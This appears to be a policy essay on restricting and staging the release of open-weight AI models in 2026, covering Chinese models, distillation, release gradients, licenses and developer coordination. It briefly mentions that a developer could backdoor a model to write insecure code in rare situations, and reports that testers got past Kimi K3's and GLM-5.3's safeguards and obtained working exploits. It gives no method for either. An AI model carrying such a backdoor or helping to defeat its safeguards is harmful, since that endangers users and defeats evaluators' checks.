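The US government has come closer to restricting Chinese models than to restricting open weights in general. In June 2026 a panel of federal agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

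Kimi K3 revived the debate in July. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes officials weighing security warnings, regulatory pressure and limits on government purchases instead of an outright ban. On 21 July, SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reported that sanctions were also possible. Two days later, Stan's *White House* (2026) reported that an official had accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 with banned Nvidia chips and by distilling American models. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

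Putting a laboratory on the Entity List might limit American access to its models less than supporters hope. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* suggests that a listing would effectively block Americans from accessing the laboratory's technology without a license. But Z.ai is already on the list, and Hugging Face, an American company, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in. The list mainly restricts what Americans may supply to a company, so it can make training models harder without stopping anyone from downloading them.

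On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. They compare the models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread through American phone networks because it was cheap and later cost the government $5 billion to replace. The report makes 12 recommendations (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The chairs would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, evaluate them systematically, and create an AI bill of materials, which lists the models inside a product. They also want an American open-weight program because they found no domestic alternative that matched the Chinese models' price and performance.

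Origin is a sensible concern for some of these uses, such as a model that controls a power company's equipment. A developer could train a model to write insecure code in rare situations, and the chairs warn that ordinary evaluations may miss such behavior. The comparison with Huawei is weaker for a model that runs on an American server, because its developer can't alter downloaded weights remotely. Replacing a model also means changing software rather than sending crews to thousands of phone towers, although the chairs say it can take months.

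Enforcing an origin rule becomes harder as people modify models. The chairs themselves point out that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. A bill of materials would help when suppliers are honest and know what they use, but it would not reveal a model whose origin an earlier supplier had hidden.

Restrictions on business use also face Amodei's objection that, as a defense against misuse, they would not reach the attackers. An example in the House report supports him. The chairs cite press accounts that someone used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean financial institutions in the fall. Keeping that model out of American companies would not have prevented the attack, and an equally capable American model with public weights would have served the attacker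 just as well.

### Penalties for distillation

Some proposals concern how a model was trained rather than its developer's nationality. The House chairs write that federal investigators found Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. They want to penalize this practice. Amodei also favors action against industrial-scale distillation, because it lets Chinese companies build better models than their limited supply of chips would otherwise allow. The open-weights letter disagrees with him on other points but accepts that targeted legal and commercial measures could address distillation.

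A penalty for distillation would be hard to apply fairly. Proxy accounts hide who is collecting the answers, and ordinary web pages now contain so much AI-generated text that a model may resemble Claude or ChatGPT without deliberate copying. Logs of suspicious accounts are better evidence than similar answers, but the American companies that hold those logs compete with the accused. Distillation is also a poor indicator of danger, since a developer can copy a harmless skill without permission or develop a dangerous one without copying.

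Measures against developers can still affect what they publish. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and predicts that the gap will grow to 12 months or more if the company loses all access to overseas computing. A longer gap would give defenders more time before the next large Chinese model, but also delay models that pose no particular danger.

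## Release rules between publishing everything and publishing nothing

Developers have options between publishing a model's weights on the day they announce it and keeping them private forever. They can publish later, publish a smaller model instead, share the weights with a few researchers, or attach conditions to their use. OpenAI made the best-known early attempt at such a release with GPT-2, and later proposals build on it.

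### GPT-2 and the release gradient

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and published it in four sizes over almost nine months:

| Date in 2019 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI worried that people would use the largest version of GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. Between release stages, it watched how people used the smaller versions and gave several universities early access to the larger ones. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of the models' text. The average was 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the largest, so the final doubling in size made little difference. The Middlebury Institute found that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detection software recognized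 about 95% of the largest version's text, which the company thought was too low to rely on alone. When OpenAI published the largest version, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

That record doesn't show whether the delay prevented misuse or there was little misuse to prevent. In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University published their own model of the same size, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing to train. So for the last two and a half months of the delay, people could already get a model similar to the one OpenAI was withholding.

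Each stage of GPT-2's release made a different model public, so outsiders could study a small version before a larger one was available. Developers now more often gradually give more people access to a single model. Early users learn about the model that will eventually come out, but usually only through the developer's interface.

In 2023, Irene Solaiman, who worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI, described release as a gradient with six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's own site, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open with data and code. Each step toward openness lets more people examine and adapt the model but leaves the developer with less control. Zhang identifies a sharp loss of control at the point where people can download the weights, because developers can reverse only the steps before it.

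### Tying openness to risk

Özcan and colleagues proposed in July 2025 that developers should open a model only as far as they can demonstrate its safety. Most models could stay fully open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download its weights, similar to how the UK Biobank and other medical databases control access to patient records. Other researchers could experiment in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can use the model but can't copy it. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these levels, which would leave most of the world without access.

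The proposal leaves the thresholds to government AI safety institutes. It also depends on what counts as demonstrating safety. Current tests can't prove that a model is safe, but Özcan and colleagues point to a more practical standard, the safety case used by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In a safety case, a developer makes a precise claim, for example that a certain kind of attacker could not use the model for a certain kind of attack, and supports it with evidence and an argument.

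Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones by residual risk, the risk that remains after the developer has applied its safeguards. For open weights, the estimate has to include the risk from versions that other people have modified, whether or not they meant harm.

| Zone | Residual risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for modified versions | Publishes the weights with documentation and basic safety practices, and watches for problems through feedback channels |
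| Yellow | Tolerable only with safeguards by the developer and by hosting platforms | Restricts or stages the release: access for vetted researchers and auditors, access for specific uses, or an API while it evaluates publication |
| Red | Unacceptable, because the model has crossed a red line | Suspends or postpones the release until a new evaluation; if the weights are already public, hosts and defenders have to limit the harm |

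The red lines cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. To place a model in a zone, Tse and colleagues weigh its abilities, who might misuse it and where people will run it against society's ability to withstand the harm. They set no numerical limits, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. They say an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

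There is some evidence that removing a model's safeguards increases its dangerous abilities more in larger models. If so, testing only the version that refuses harmful requests underestimates the risk more for a very large model than for a small one.

If a model is in the yellow zone because people could modify it dangerously, a staged release to 10 partners and then 1,000 customers doesn't change what people could do with the weights after publication. The delay can still help if the developer learns that the model is less dangerous than it feared, if defenders fix the flaws the model can find, or if somebody else publishes an equally capable model, which lowers the added risk. If none of these happens, the model should still be in the yellow zone at the end of the delay.

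Zhang's taxonomy, completed in June 2026, deals with an earlier step, deciding whose misuse to test for. Before testing, evaluators would rate an imagined attacker on the six attributes listed earlier, much as medical researchers publish their analysis plan before a trial. Technical skill, for example, runs from writing prompts to changing weights and inventing new methods. Money is divided into five bands, from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time runs from under a day to over six months. A small extremist cell might have little money or equipment but a lot of knowledge and patience.

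Without such a profile, two laboratories can report different risks for the same model because they assumed different attackers. Zhang's method reveals this disagreement but doesn't resolve it or determine how much risk is acceptable. It could supply a missing part of the other two proposals, because safety cases and zones both depend on assumptions about who will have the weights.

### What happened between launch and publication in 2026

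Several developers introduced large models in 2026 before publishing their weights, but only one of the four gaps below had a clear safety purpose.

| Model | Introduced | Weights published | What is known about the time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July | Moonshot sold access; government testers ran some security tests |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 28 August | Z.ai ran extra safety evaluations and gave security partners access |
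| Mistral Large 4 | Early October | Late October | Mistral trained the model further |
| Muse Spark | April | October, as Muse Spark Open | Meta kept the April model closed; the link to safety checks is unclear |

UK AISI and CAISI published their results for Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's scheduled release of the weights. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Their overall estimate of its hacking ability came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks. According to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), AISI planned to compare Kimi K3 with closed models on its usual tests only after the weights were public, which was too late to affect the release. Moonshot released the weights on schedule even though the testers had found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

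Moonshot also had a commercial reason to hurry. It lacked the computing capacity to serve some customers, Scientific American reported, and other companies could serve them.

Z.ai treated its release date more flexibly. According to the German site KIberblick, the company first held back the weights to strengthen its safeguards, because GLM-5.3 had become better at finding security flaws than planned. On ExploitGym, which tests the ability to write working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 105 with a two-hour limit, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. The announced date then passed without a release. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, present this release as an example of good practice, in which security partners tested the model first, more customers then got access, and the weights came last.

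The extra two weeks didn't solve the main problem. After publication, researchers still got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of their simulated attempts, and the model wrote working attacks on Firefox. Z.ai may have fixed other faults during that time, and its partners had a short head start. But the company appears to have used the delay to prepare for publication rather than to decide whether to publish.

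Stanciuc reports that during the gap, Mistral raised its model's score on a coding test from 28% to 41% with three weeks of additional reinforcement learning, guided by customers' feedback. Mistral also advertised the final version's skill at finding and repairing security flaws, and some customers were already using the model to look for ways to break into their own software. Any safety tests of the early version would therefore have been out of date. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected abilities whenever a developer makes an important change to the training method or data, which would include these three weeks of training.

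Meta's six months would have been long enough for thorough testing, but the company may have spent much of that time building a different version, since it designed Muse Spark Open partly for desktop computers.

### What the new licenses ask for

Licenses also changed in 2026, mostly to bring in money. Willison points out that Kimi K3's license is stricter than Kimi K2's because larger hosting businesses now need a separate agreement with Moonshot AI. Moonshot exempts companies that use the model internally, build it into a specific feature of a product, or go through a certified host. The license requires users to obey the law but has no terms on monitoring customers or checking who they are.

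*开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that MiniMax banned all commercial use of M2.7, then allowed it for M3 with a revenue limit of $20 million. It also reports that DeepSeek kept a permissive license for V4 Pro and instead raised its own prices at peak hours by 350%.

Z.ai's license for GLM-5.3 requires companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a security review before they offer the model to others, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome. The requirement covers the largest cloud companies, which probably already have security teams, and exempts nearly all the smaller hosts that might not have them.

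Moonshot's $20 million revenue limit covers many more companies, but not SiliconFlow, the largest independent Chinese host, whose 2025 revenue was only about $7.7 million according to 虎嗅网. A revenue limit works for collecting fees, since small hosts owe little, but an attacker can use a small host with weak checks just as well as a large one.

### Five rules for a model with 10 trillion parameters

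Suppose a developer has trained a model with 10 trillion parameters but otherwise built it like Kimi K3. Moonshot AI lists Kimi K3 as having 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters. If everything scales in proportion, the new model has about 370 billion active parameters and its files take up 5.6 terabytes. Six H200 servers could hold it with about a terabyte to spare, and renting them at $3 per chip-hour would cost about $3,500 a day. The developer already sells access. Its tests show that the model is better at hacking than any open-weight model, but they are inconclusive about whether it would help someone make a biological weapon.

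The developer could choose among five rules:

| Rule | Who can use the full model at launch | Who has its weights after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | Anyone, through a host or on rented servers | Anyone |
| Publish after six months | The developer's customers | Anyone |
| Publish only a smaller version | The developer's customers | The developer |
| Give vetted researchers access | The developer's customers and approved researchers | The developer and any researchers it lets download them |
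| Publish with duties on hosts | Anyone a host accepts, or who rents servers | Anyone |

**Publishing at once** relies on the cost of hardware to keep attackers away. It best serves hosting companies, governments, large firms, customers who want a choice of hosts, and researchers who can pay for servers.

Tse and colleagues describe four kinds of actor: ordinary users, skilled developers with a single server, professional teams, and groups with resources like those of an AI developer. This model is too large for a single server, so the skilled developers couldn't retrain it on their own equipment. But a professional team could modify it and publish the result, and ordinary users could then use that version through a careless host.

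Judging by Zhang's figures, cost would limit how long attackers could run the model privately but might not keep them out. In a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000, enough to rent the six servers for two weeks. A ransomware group with $1 million could rent them for more than nine months, while someone who wants a few answers about a pathogen might need them for just a day. Zhang puts commercially available computing in the lowest tier of infrastructure, so an attacker without a data center needs only enough money. Because the biology tests were inconclusive, publishing at once would irreversibly release the weights before the developer knew whether the model could give dangerous help with biology.

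**A fixed delay** of six months rests on the assumption that an ability found in a very large model will stay scarce for that long. The delay gives the model's developer a period of exclusive sales and defenders time to prepare. AISI similarly describes the gap between closed and open models as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act. A browser that updates weekly could issue about 26 updates in six months, but its developers would need to use the model during that time to find the flaws. If the model's developer let only its largest customers use it, most defenders would gain little.

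For security, delaying a release works best when the model is at the frontier. Clark reports that in June, open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in AISI's security tests, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the gap stays in that range, a six-month delay would end about when other open models caught up. A two-year delay would give defenders little more time, because attackers would use those other models instead.

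A fixed release date doesn't depend on what the tests find. After six months, the developer might still not know whether the model helps with biological weapons, and defenses against them could take years to develop. A better rule would set a minimum delay and also require certain test results before publication. The developer would need to say in advance which results would prevent publication, because otherwise it could always find a reason to publish.

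**Publishing only a smaller version** rests on the idea that the dangerous abilities depend on size and most useful ones don't. A smaller version suits people with their own hardware, who could never have run the large model but can fit one with 30 billion parameters on a gaming graphics card. The developer keeps the income from the full model.

Publishing only a smaller version fails if that version keeps the abilities that made the large one dangerous. The developer would probably train it partly on the large model's answers. If it learned half of the large model's hacking ability, anyone with a gaming graphics card could use that ability without paying $3,500 a day to run the large model. Publishing the small model could therefore help an ordinary attacker more than publishing the large one. The developer has to test each version separately, including after retraining it as an attacker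 would.

Researchers would also lose the chance to study the large model, even though some problems may appear only at that size. Customers who needed the full model could get it only from the developer, so the rule would do little to limit concentrated power.

**Access for vetted researchers** is based on the assumption that so few people can run the model that a short list would exclude hardly anyone. But the list would leave out companies and hosts that could run it, and would help well-equipped universities and auditors most. Choosing who is on the list also gives the developer power over its critics. An independent committee could choose instead, as is done for some medical databases.

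People approved to download a model can leak it. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama models only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. This model's 5.6 terabytes would fit on one large disk, so its size would do little to prevent a similar leak.

A sandbox avoids that problem, and it is more practical for a very large model because most researchers would need somebody else's machines anyway, so they lose less by never holding the files. One copy on six rented servers would cost about $1.3 million a year and could serve many groups. Six servers would still be too few for some studies. Fully retraining the model, at 16 bytes per parameter, needs about 160 terabytes of memory, or roughly twelve GB200 racks. Auditors would probably have to borrow the developer's machines to find out what a well-funded attacker could turn the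 model into.

**Publishing with duties on hosts** relies on most people needing a hosting company to use such a large model. The rules could require hosts to check customers' identities, look for signs of attacks and report serious incidents. Ordinary customers could still choose among several hosts, and defenders could ask for approval in advance.

The developer could write these duties into its license, but they would be hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's models for military work although the license prohibited it. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that conditions on a model don't reliably carry over when somebody uploads a modified copy. A law would be stronger than a license within its own territory, but customers could use hosts in other countries.

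Neither duty would stop a customer who rents six servers, with 48 chips in total, and installs the model privately. Server companies could check the identity of everyone who rents that many chips, but an order of that size is ordinary for a research group or a start-up. The duties would also lose much of their effect once smaller models could do the same things. Until then, they would make casual misuse harder while placing a moderate burden on everyone else.

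Whether this model could seriously help someone with biological weapons is still unknown, and that matters more than its size. Duties on hosts would not rule this out, since a private user might need the model for only a day. The developer could withhold the weights, let researchers and security teams use the model in a sandbox, and set tests it must pass before publication. If the tests ruled out serious help with biological weapons, it would be easier to justify publishing the weights with duties on hosts, after a delay for software repairs.

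### When another developer publishes anyway

All of these rules lose force when somebody else publishes a comparable model. If nothing else changes, the time a developer gains for defenders is

the shorter of (its own delay, the time until a comparable model is public).

If Moonshot had withheld Kimi K3's weights for six months, it would have delayed public access to that level of hacking ability by only about a month. Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which appears to be better at hacking, 32 days after Kimi K3's actual release. Alibaba also introduced an early version of a 2.4-trillion-parameter model three days after Kimi K3's launch and promised to publish its weights, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Moonshot would have lost customers and influence for a small gain in safety.

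The calculation assumes that Z.ai would have acted the same way whatever Moonshot did. Z.ai might have waited longer if GLM-5.3 had been the first open-weight model with such abilities, because releasing it would have added more risk. A developer that holds back a model can therefore make others more likely to hold back theirs, while releasing it makes later releases easier to defend.

A simple model shows when developers could keep to an agreement. Imagine two developers with equally capable models. Each gains g by publishing, and each suffers a loss s, in legal trouble, reputation or concern for the public, if at least one of the models becomes public:

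| | The other publishes | The other waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Publish** | g − s | g − s |
| **Wait** | −s | 0 |

If the other developer publishes, waiting only gives up the gain g. If the other waits, waiting too is the better choice when s is larger than g. Each developer then needs only to trust that the other will wait, and shared tests and public commitments could provide that trust. When g is larger than s, each gains by publishing whatever the other does, so promises are not enough and somebody has to penalize publication or reward restraint. Real developers also differ in how dangerous they think their models are, which makes trust harder even when s is large.

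The same problem affects closed developers. Özcan and colleagues note that Anthropic warned in 2025 that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons. They also note that an updated version of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous, but no common standard required anyone to check before DeepSeek published it.

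Few companies can train very large models, which makes agreement easier. The companies that have published or announced open-weight models above two trillion parameters are Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax, all Chinese companies that the Chinese government could reach. But an agreement limited to models of that size would have left out GLM-5.3, which has 700 billion parameters. To cover such models, developers would have to base the agreement on abilities instead of size and include many more companies.

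Some of the people who build these models support cooperation. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a 28 July letter signed by 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter concerns the speed of development rather than the release of weights, but limits on either would require a way for competitors to verify that others are holding back. Publication is easier to verify than training because everyone can see when weights appear, but by then nobody can take them back, and the only remaining response is to penalize the developer.
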